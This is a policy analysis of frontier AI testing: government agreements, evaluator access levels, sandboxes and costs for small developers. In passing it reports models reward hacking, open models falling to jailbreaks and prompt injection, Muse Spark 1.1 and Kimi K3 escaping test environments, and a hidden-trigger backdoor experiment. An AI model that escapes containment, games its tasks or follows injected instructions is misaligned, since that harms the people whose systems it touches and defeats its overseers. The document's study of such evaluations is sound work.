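The best defence of industry's influence is that the leading laboratories see dangerous capabilities first and employ many of the people who know how to test for them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* why this expertise is scarce. A test stops being informative once every strong model passes it, so useful questions have to be close to the limit of what the best models can do. Few people can write such questions, and in the paper's model the cost of each new one rises at an increasing rate as AI models improve. A standards committee without these experts would produce tests that are already out of date.

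The laboratories' knowledge of testing is a strong argument for consulting them, but not for letting them make the final decision. The UK AI Security Institute and METR have both built testing software that outsiders can use, so companies are not the only ones with this knowledge. Industry practice also has gaps. Paskov and colleagues note that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but not what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards. A standard copied from that practice would have saved Meta money and missed one of the main risks of an open-weight model.

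Private companies also have too little reason to pay for good tests. Esposito and Zhang assume that a company that makes a test receives only a share α of the test's value to society, and that it stops spending when another dollar would bring it only one dollar in return. If α is 0.3, that last dollar still creates about $3.33 of value for society. The conclusion depends on α being below 1, which is a reasonable assumption for dangerous capability evaluations because they mostly protect people who never pay for them.

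### Proposed safeguards

Esposito and Zhang want tests to be publicly funded and independently controlled. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply shared methods without becoming a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's new office could better judge an IVO's plan if it had government-funded tests to compare it with. Public funding would also reduce the weight of the Forum's reports by giving officials and small developers another source.

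Open drafting needs limits because developers could train their models on published test questions. Esposito and Zhang suggest publishing the procedures but keeping the current questions secret. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, hiding the content and scoring of tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten of 13 tests, but widened it on the other three. Regulators could also make claims of capture much easier to check by publishing a record of who met the drafters and which changes they asked for.

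For Europe, Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent taskforce of vetted independent researchers, housed within one of the AI Act's advisory bodies, to keep the evaluation standards up to date. They also want tests that any organisation can run on its own equipment, partly to reduce the pressure towards concentration from compliance costs. The taskforce would need staff who understand the newest models, so it would face the same shortage of experts as the IVOs.

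Several third-party evaluators have drawn up conditions for their own work. Dave and colleagues report that these cover access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. These conditions would protect small developers as well as the public, since an evaluator with a stake in OpenAI would have reason to be harsh with OpenAI's competitors.

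Small developers could also have reserved seats. The EU already pays Small Business Standards to represent small firms in standards work, so that each company does not have to send an engineer. Open-weight developers have no similar representative, and many of them are volunteers. The FRONTIER Act would let the department form expert panels to advise on IVO licences, but it does not say who should sit on them. Small and open-weight developers would bring their own interests to those panels, but they would be the most likely to notice when a proposed test assumed that the developer had a large safety team or could switch its model off.

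## Which developers get government and third-party testing

Independent verification organizations do not exist yet, so a model gets an outside test before release only if its developer arranges one. Most publicly known arrangements involve the same few companies.

### Companies with testing agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The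 agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

Companies also give early access to UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation. Much of the public record comes from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests. The table is incomplete because companies do not have to announce tests, and NIST does not name the models in its 40 evaluations. A dash means the company is not one of the five with CAISI agreements.

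| Developer | CAISI agreement | Outside tests on record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | The US and UK institutes tested o1 jointly before release; METR tested GPT-5; the company submitted GPT-6 Astra for federal review |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Outside evaluations form part of its risk assessments before release |
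| Microsoft | May 2026 | No model named |
| xAI | May 2026 | Gray Swan, a security company, tested Grok 4.7 after release |
| Meta | — | Irregular, a private testing company, tested Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Nvidia | — | Gray Swan tested an open Nemotron model after release |
| DeepSeek | — | CAISI tested its published models |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | — | Gray Swan tested their open models after release |

### The June 2026 order

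President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opened another route to testing, through the security agencies. It gave agencies 60 days to build classified benchmarks for hacking ability and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that may use it early.

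The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Those partners may get a model well before the public does, so the government's access could start earlier than the 30 days before public release that press reports usually describe. If a developer planned a month of testing with partners, the government could see the model two months before ordinary customers. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

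The order does not authorise a licence. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a small developer could not demand a review. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

Officials improvised for the first eight weeks, without published criteria or deadlines, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). In that time the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's newest models, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Nobody published the criteria for choosing which organisations received access.

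The administration finished the framework by August 1 and discussed it with companies three days later. The invited companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*). Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. His sources expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI. They also said companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Industry executives thought skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

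The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had already pointed out that companies not briefed by officials would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. This problem mainly affects smaller developers.

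Government testing has become less open since then. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing research. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others hope closer ties will bring more money.

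The companies that signed September's White House accord met officials again in December. They promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent oversight board meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Those promises add more outside checking for companies that already have the most.

### What a developer gains

Government testers can compare a model's output with classified knowledge of how states build weapons or break into networks. A developer can hire virologists and hackers, but it ordinarily cannot make that comparison itself. Small companies need this help more than large ones because they are less likely to employ people with security clearances.

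Testers can also find weaknesses before criminals do, so the developer can fix them before releasing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how they worked and their known flaws, so that testers could look for ways around the filters.

The credibility that testing gives a developer with customers is harder to measure. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* links the review to questions of vendor trust and company purchasing. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that a government institute had examined, but the secrecy of the federal framework weakens this advantage because customers cannot check what the government tested or whether the model did well.

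A developer that has worked with an agency before might also get through a later review faster, as Carpenter's model of product approval would predict. There is little evidence of this so far. Anthropic had worked with CAISI for almost two years when the Commerce Department made it suspend its models, and OpenAI still had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to The Standard, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

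### Tests after release

Outsiders usually test open-weight models after publication, often without the developer's request. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it could test without DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the weights. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the most secure of the three answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

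Competition with China is part of the reason for such tests. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements with American companies. This purpose gives CAISI reason to publish a rival's failures and little reason to help the rival fix them before publication, though it does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. Now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders may not see even these results.

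Private testers have filled part of the gap. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a self-funded public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One risk it covers is prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time against an open Nvidia model and 2.3 percent of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

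Open models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were also among the worst for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task). But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did this in 50.9 and 62.8 percent of cases, so open weights cannot fully explain it. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan build 12 of the 17 benchmarks but still got a bad result. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and says it has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

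A test like this is free for a small developer and needs no staff. But the developer may learn of a flaw at the same time as its customers and attackers.

### Three levels of access

Testers get different levels of access to models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels based on how deeply testers can examine a model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. They match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means.

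| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including the model's reasoning, versions without refusal training, and filters switched off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
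| AL2 | Also further training on the tester's data, the probability of each output, and sampling controls | Also tool settings and descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal calculations, training with a custom objective, and full access to the filters | Also detailed training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

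Deeper access saves time as well as revealing more. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer with probability p each time a tester asks. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particular answer each time it is asked, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. With AL2 access, a tester who already knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly from the model's output probabilities.

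Each level requires more work from the developer's staff. At AL1, engineers have to keep and serve versions of the model that customers never see, lawyers have to negotiate confidentiality terms, and someone has to answer the testers' questions for a month. At AL2, the developer also has to give outsiders a secure way to retrain the model and written accounts of internal tests. At AL3, security staff would also have to control access to training data and full transcripts, some of which could help an attacker or a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison, as companies do for audits in other industries, and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

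They give no figures for staff time, but the same evaluation would take up a larger share of a small company's capacity. If one engineer spends 20 business days on it, a company with ten technical employees loses a tenth of its technical capacity for that month, compared with a thousandth for a company with 1,000. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today", but it may not be within reach for a start-up that has just trained its first large model.

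The leading companies have not always given outside evaluators even the lowest level of access. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also found no sign that outside evaluators had used white-box methods, which need the model access that AL3 adds, on a closed model. They relied on public documents and may have missed private arrangements.

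Testers of open models can use those methods as soon as the weights are public. They can inspect the internal calculations and retrain the model for as long as they like, although they still lack the developer's internal reports and training data. Tests of open models can therefore go deeper than tests of closed models, but they happen later. A tester studying what a determined attacker could do may learn more from an open model, but too late to affect the decision to release it.

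### Testers short of time

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. Several testing groups often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how many requests they can send. At 500 requests a day, the 3,000 attempts in the earlier example would take six days, about as long as some testers get for the whole evaluation.

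The tests are also becoming more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious unpublished flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, a quarter to half of the $2 million example budget used earlier.

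CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. That is enough for only five such testing budgets. If Congress gave CAISI more models to examine without more money, the center would have to test each one less thoroughly or make some developers wait.

An agency can test more models with the same capacity by building one test and running it on many of them. In October, Scale AI published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A test like this would take up little or no staff time at the developer, but it cannot replace weeks of expert work on one model.

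### Why the same companies come first

The simplest explanation is that testers choose the models they expect to be dangerous. The best closed models are usually the first to gain a new ability, and experts rarely learn anything about the frontier from testing a weak model. On this view, small developers go untested because testing their models is less useful.

Risk explains the August exemption less well. The federal framework leaves out even Chinese open models that rival the best American ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, the case for testing before release should be stronger for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

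Testers also depend on companies for access. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, and "you have to stay on their good side". The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. This explains much of the pattern in the table, because a company that wants its closed model tested early can offer testers access, while testers can examine a published model without asking.

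Critics suspect favouritism towards established companies. The secret terms and the guest list for the August meeting support this suspicion, since a start-up that was not invited could not know what the government wanted. But the exemption for open models was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, as The Straits Times notes. The framework puts its burden on three of the largest developers, and one of its beneficiaries, Nvidia, has a higher market value than any of them.

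If CAISI or METR had refused a small laboratory's request for a test, or left it in a queue for months, that would be much better evidence of favouritism. The agreements, company documents and press reports discussed here contain no such case, nor any case of an institute helping a small developer before release. The lack of complaints proves little, because a start-up that still hopes for a test has good reason to keep quiet. CAISI could clear this up by publishing how many developers of each size have asked for a test and how long they waited.

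### Should open models be in the review?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing a model's weights does not make the model less dangerous. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke out of a test environment and altered another company's systems after a testing firm's mistake. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the same checks. He also cites researchers who found that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 had escaped its test bed. He attributes the exemption for open-weight models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association to prevent a ban on Chinese open models. He agrees that such a ban would be a mistake.

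Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can do the same to closed models, by retraining them or training another model on their answers. This is his weakest argument, since the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer who tries this. A better answer is that a good test measures what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests did before it published gpt-oss.

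The more serious objection is that models would have to pass review before release. MacCarthy supports this. He would ban models that failed and require every developer to comply before gaining access to the American market. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation", according to The Straits Times. He was speaking of AI rules in general, but the burden would be greater for open models, because a developer whose model failed could not choose to sell limited access instead.

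MacCarthy thinks such a ban could work because most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and the law can reach both. The ban would reach less than he suggests, because someone who already had a copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open could run it on two powerful desktop computers without a cloud company. He accepts that American law would not reach developers and servers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China to deal with them.

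Review does not have to include a veto. De Mooy accepts security review in principle, but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and clear outcomes. Export rules already work similarly, in that limits on things like processor speed are public but the government's assessment methods are secret. With a public threshold based on compute or tested abilities, most small open-weight developers would know that the review did not apply to them.

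To increase the number of open models, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating on security. In return, they would regularly publish open versions of their models once these had passed independent risk evaluations. Start-ups could build on the published models, but small laboratories that train their own open models would face stronger free competitors. The legal protection would go to the laboratories that already have the closest ties to testers.

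A review with no deadline would pose the greatest risk to open-weight start-ups, which would have to hold back their weights while CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Google.

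## Public testing, sandboxes and shared tools for small developers

An exemption spares a small developer the cost of testing, but it also leaves the model untested. Governments and researchers have proposed ways to make testing cheaper. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that compliance for a model at the European threshold would cost €0.98 million, with about half going to internal evaluations, 37 percent to documents and a quality system, and 14 percent to an outside evaluation. The proposals would reduce different parts of this cost.

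| Remedy | Cost it reduces | Cost it leaves | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Legal advice, and guesswork about what a regulator will accept | Computing and staff for the tests | Due in every EU country by August 2027; Utah, Texas and Singapore have their own schemes |
| Free testing software | Writing and checking the tests | Computing, and people who can bring out a model's abilities | In use |
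| Public computing | Chips | Specialist staff | SB 53 provides for a plan |
| Government testing | Outside evaluation | Staff time to support testers; waiting | Small budget in the US |
| Automated compliance | Paperwork and routine tests | Trials with people; fixed waiting periods | Partly demonstrated |
| Small "analog" models | Outsiders' safety research | The developer's own tests | Proposal |

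### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under an authority's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Chapter VI of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance during the tests. It then writes an exit report that the firm can use as evidence of compliance. Small firms generally take part free of charge, and a firm that follows the plan in good faith does not face fines under the Act. For a start-up without lawyers, the main benefit is learning what the regulator will accept before it launches.

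Few countries have a working sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) still counted only one working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline.

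Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on that experience to publish guidelines in December. A sandbox can therefore help firms that never took part. It also gives the first participants some influence over everyone else's guidance, which benefits small firms only if they get enough of the places.

The amendments that postponed the deadline also widened the available help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges in its recitals that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It extends several measures for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, which should make the increase in duties more gradual as a company grows. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for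 the systems it supervises, with priority for small firms, start-ups and small mid-caps.

These sandboxes offer little to a start-up that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The Act's sandbox rules cover AI systems, such as software that grades students, and the exit report helps a firm through the assessment required for high-risk systems. The duty to evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risk is separate. European sandboxes therefore mainly reduce the kind of cost behind the 17 percent estimate and do little to lower the cost of dangerous capability evaluations.

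Sandboxes may also vary in quality. They are paid for from national or other funds, according to European Digital Innovation Hubs' *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. Marcelin also cites a World Bank report on financial technology, which found that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

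Utah and Texas relax some of their own laws for AI companies. Since 2024, Utah's AI office has negotiated agreements with individual companies, including ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, and Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need. These schemes don't reduce a frontier developer's duties under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because Utah and Texas can't waive other states' laws.

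Singapore focuses on testing. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Pairing saves organisations from having to find their own tester, which could matter a great deal where assessors are scarce. But the pilot covered finished applications, and its participants concluded that they could not expect to find suitable ready-made test data.

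### What the British sandbox did for firms

The best evidence on whether sandboxes help firms comes from Britain, where the financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 for financial technology. Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. They also found that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting. They attribute the extra funding to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

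The regulator chose who entered, however, and it looked for genuine innovations that were ready to test. In the first two rounds it accepted 50 of 146 applicants. If 60 percent of the accepted firms would have raised money without the sandbox, compared with 40 percent of the rejected ones, a simple comparison would show accepted firms as 50 percent more likely to raise money even if the sandbox had no effect.

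Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing early entrants with firms the regulator picked for later groups. Some doubt remains, because a firm may apply just as it starts looking for investors. Their results also cannot show that small firms as a group gained. If investors treat admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality, some of the money may otherwise have gone to equally good firms that did not get in.

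The British firms also needed the regulator's authorisation to do business, so a sandbox helped them meet a legal requirement. SB 53 and RAISE do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A sandbox would be more useful under the American AI Security Act, where a first-time developer could use it to learn how the National Security Agency's review works before its release date depended on that review.

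### Free tests and the work around them

UK AISI publishes Inspect, free software that gives a model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Its companion, Inspect Evals, is a collection of ready-made tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months of maintaining the collection in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. At the end of that period it held more than 70 tests, including Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and AgentHarm, which measures how well a model's safeguards work when it acts as an agent.

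Keeping the tests usable takes constant work. Volunteer engineers rebuild published tests in groups of five to ten, with each group working for five weeks under a project manager. They run leading models on part of each test and compare the scores with the published ones. A gap of more than 5 percent prompts an investigation. Such gaps are fairly common because researchers often omit details such as the exact model settings. Someone has to repeat the manual checks whenever a test is updated.

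Money limits the checking too. Volunteers often run only a random 10 to 20 percent of a test, or spend at most $100, and Abbas and colleagues accept that this may miss rare but important cases. The tests are free to start-ups because UK AISI, a government body, paid for development and maintenance, and the charitable grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups. If that support ended, a small developer probably could not maintain its own copy as a large laboratory could.

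A developer that downloads a free test still has to pay for the computing to run it, usually several times. To decide how many repeats, K, are worth paying for, the maintainers use a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic:

(average variance between repeated answers to the same question) ÷ K ≪ (variance between questions)

If the two variances are 0.10 and 0.12 on a test of 100 questions, the standard error of the score is 4.7 percentage points with one run, 3.6 with ten and 3.5 with a hundred. Ten runs are enough, but even eight runs of the nine agent benchmarks priced earlier would cost about $35,600.

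Skilled staff are harder to replace than computing. Abbas and colleagues test models without prompts or tools tailored to each one, which keeps comparisons consistent, and they accept that this can favour some models. A dangerous capability evaluation, however, needs the model's best performance. A developer without staff who can draw that out might run Cybench, get a low score and publish a falsely reassuring result.

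Free software could therefore reduce a small developer's cost of reporting a test much more than its cost of testing well. A regulator that accepted a default Inspect score as proof of safety would be treating any reported test as a well-run one.

Some tests also can't be downloaded, because researchers keep the questions private. Abbas and colleagues say there is no standard way to access them without risking a leak. They propose a trusted body to hold private tests. They also propose a shared database of results, because organisations now waste computing by repeating one another's runs. Developers that adapt an open model could start from the original model's results in the database and test only what their changes might have affected.

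### Computing and testing at public expense

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI research and safety testing. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in July 2025, a 14-member consortium would first plan the cluster and, by January 1, 2027, report on its estimated cost, possible funding sources and who should be allowed to use it. The CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the legislature appropriated money for them, so SB 53 alone could not reduce anyone's testing costs in 2026.

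The consortium's seats go to universities and national laboratories, unions, public-interest groups and technical experts, with none reserved for start-ups or open-weight developers. If the University of California hosts the cluster, the university may accept private donations for it. A large company that donated chips might gain some say over which projects used them.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised ten times CAISI's current budget, or $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and the July bill dropped the authorisation.

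The draft also required the government to build testbeds for AI security with federal laboratories and private companies. It offered maintainers of critical open-source software grants for patching and security checks, and required AI companies to give them models that can find and fix flaws. These maintainers do not train open-weight models, so the clause would not have paid for any evaluations. But it set a useful precedent by requiring large laboratories to give smaller organisations an expensive tool.

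Congress could also make the largest developers pay for public testing. The FRONTIER Act already contains a registration fee for large developers. Another option is a levy of 0.1 percent of AI spending. A laboratory that spent $10 billion a year would pay $10 million, as much as CAISI's budget, and one that spent $333 million would pay $333,000. Unlike a fixed testing cost, the levy would take the same share of every payer's AI spending, and smaller developers could get tests without paying.

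American drug regulation shows the risk of funding a regulator through industry fees. Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA fees when they apply to sell a new drug, and a small company can get the fee waived on its first application. The fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the next version with the industry, including targets for how quickly it reviews applications. An AI testing agency that relied on such fees might come to favour the companies that pay them.

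Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the levy in law as a share of spending, so the agency would have nothing to negotiate. It could also reserve some of the testers' time for small developers. Without such a rule, the companies that paid for the service would have a good argument for using most of it.

### Automated compliance

The legal scholar Paul Ohm (2025) argues in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will drive the cost of complying with most regulation close to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect larger costs to remain. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree with each other about AI regulation, but both think software could take over many of the tasks that testing laws require.

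Their list includes running standard safety tests, searching for weaknesses in a model, tracking changes in the law, filing transparency reports and answering regulators' questions. It excludes anything that needs human participants, physical security or a fixed period of time, such as a study of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen or a 60-day government review.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty begins only when software can meet it cheaply. Their example is a law that would fine anyone who, without authorisation, exported the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million in computing and raised a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by half. The law would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at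 most 1 percent.

Such a tool would reduce fixed costs more than any other remedy here. A developer with a yearly budget of $10 million would pay 0.1 percent of it ($10,000) per model, instead of spending 20 percent on a $2 million testing budget. It would still pay a larger share than a big rival, but the amount would be too small to keep it out of the market.

The tool would also be hard to certify. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, its makers would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss, and nobody has that many. The trigger might therefore never operate, or operate long after the danger had arrived. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could delay regulation too long and that somebody could use the tool's score to guide the training of a more dangerous model.

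Developers have so far automated only parts of compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier report that some leading laboratories already use models to look for weaknesses in other models, and that compliance staff find AI tools helpful. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that it is hard to say when automated compliance will arrive or how quickly costs will fall in the meantime.

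Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose a system of two programs but do not build it. The Inspector would check an AI system against the law, and the Mechanic would fix any problems the Inspector found, for example by retraining the model or correcting a dataset. The Inspector would then check again. Existing tools read a company's documents or logs, or test its models and data, but none does all of these.

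Marino and Lane also propose a way to measure how well such programs perform, using a collection of complete AI systems that human experts have already judged lawful or unlawful. The collection would be difficult to create because experts may disagree about what a law requires. Marino and Lane worry most about an Inspector that approves an unlawful system, since the developer would then have no reason to fix it. A small company without its own lawyers would be the least likely to notice the mistake.

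Automating compliance could also give leading laboratories new power over their competitors. The most capable compliance tools may run on their models, so a small developer might have to buy tools from a rival and share its safety documents with that rival. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have obeyed the law. The tool's developer would then partly decide what counts as obeying the law. They recommend approving tools only where several vendors can supply them, which would help keep prices down. Small developers would also need confidentiality rules to protect their secrets.

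### Small open models from the large laboratories

Another proposal would put part of the burden on the leading laboratories. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) argues that any company that releases a frontier model should publish a much smaller version within one to three months. This "analog" would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the original's parameters, be trained on the same data and on the original model's answers, and come with a licence that lets almost anyone use it. Universities and start-ups could then study how to make such models safer without access to the original.

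The proposal depends on whether findings about a small model also apply to a large one. In one experiment, researchers found an adjustment to a small model's internal calculations that stopped it from acting on a hidden trigger. When they translated the adjustment for two larger models, the unwanted behaviour fell from nearly 100 percent of cases to less than 5 percent. In another experiment, adjustments found in models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters also worked in one with 8 billion.

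These results are encouraging, but the largest model in the two experiments was only six to eight times the size of the smallest one that supplied an adjustment. Under the proposed rule, the original would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Narmeen Oozeer, who led the first experiment, also co-wrote the proposal, and all of its co-authors work at the AI company Martian, so a replication by others would be especially useful.

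Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for training. A model with a trillion parameters, like Mistral Large 4, would need an analog with 5 billion to 50 billion. If costs rise in proportion to size, the largest analog in that range would cost about $580,000, which is a small amount for a leading laboratory. But the proposal takes its definition of a frontier model from existing rules such as the EU AI Act, so a start-up with an $11 million training run could also have to produce an analog. Even the $93,000 analog would add almost 1 percent to the start-up's computing bill.

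An analog would not replace a dangerous capability evaluation. It might be unable to plan a cyberattack that the original could carry out, so a low score would be weak evidence about the original's capabilities. Attacks might also transfer between the two models as well as safety methods do, and outsiders could practise on the analog before attacking the original. For this reason, Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before publication.

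Small laboratories could gain from better safety methods, and start-ups could build products on the analogs. Laboratories that publish their own small models would face more competition from free models made by the market leaders, who would also choose how to train and distil each one. Complying with the law would give the leaders a foothold in the open-model market without their having to lobby for it.

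### Cheaper tests and open weights

Cheaper tests would not remove the main conflict between testing rules and open release, because an open developer with a bad result would still have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. For example, the $10,000 tool in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law would spare a small developer an expensive study, but a positive result could still stop the developer from publishing its weights without authorisation.

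A sandbox does not fit open models well either. An authority can protect participants in a hosted chatbot trial by ending it, but it cannot end a trial of weights that people have already downloaded. The developer of an open model could use the sandbox before publication, with selected testers running the model on the developer's computers. That would be ordinary testing with a regulator present, and would give no evidence of what strangers might do with the weights.

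Government testing could help developers of open models more if it came before release and had a fixed deadline. The developers would also need to know in advance which results would count against them.

The analog proposal suggests a way for open developers to get some evidence about misuse while they can still withhold the full model. A laboratory that planned to publish a model with a trillion parameters could first publish a version with 20 billion, watch how outsiders removed its safeguards, and use what it learned to decide whether to publish the larger one. This would delay the main release by some weeks, and the small version would not reveal everything the large one could do.
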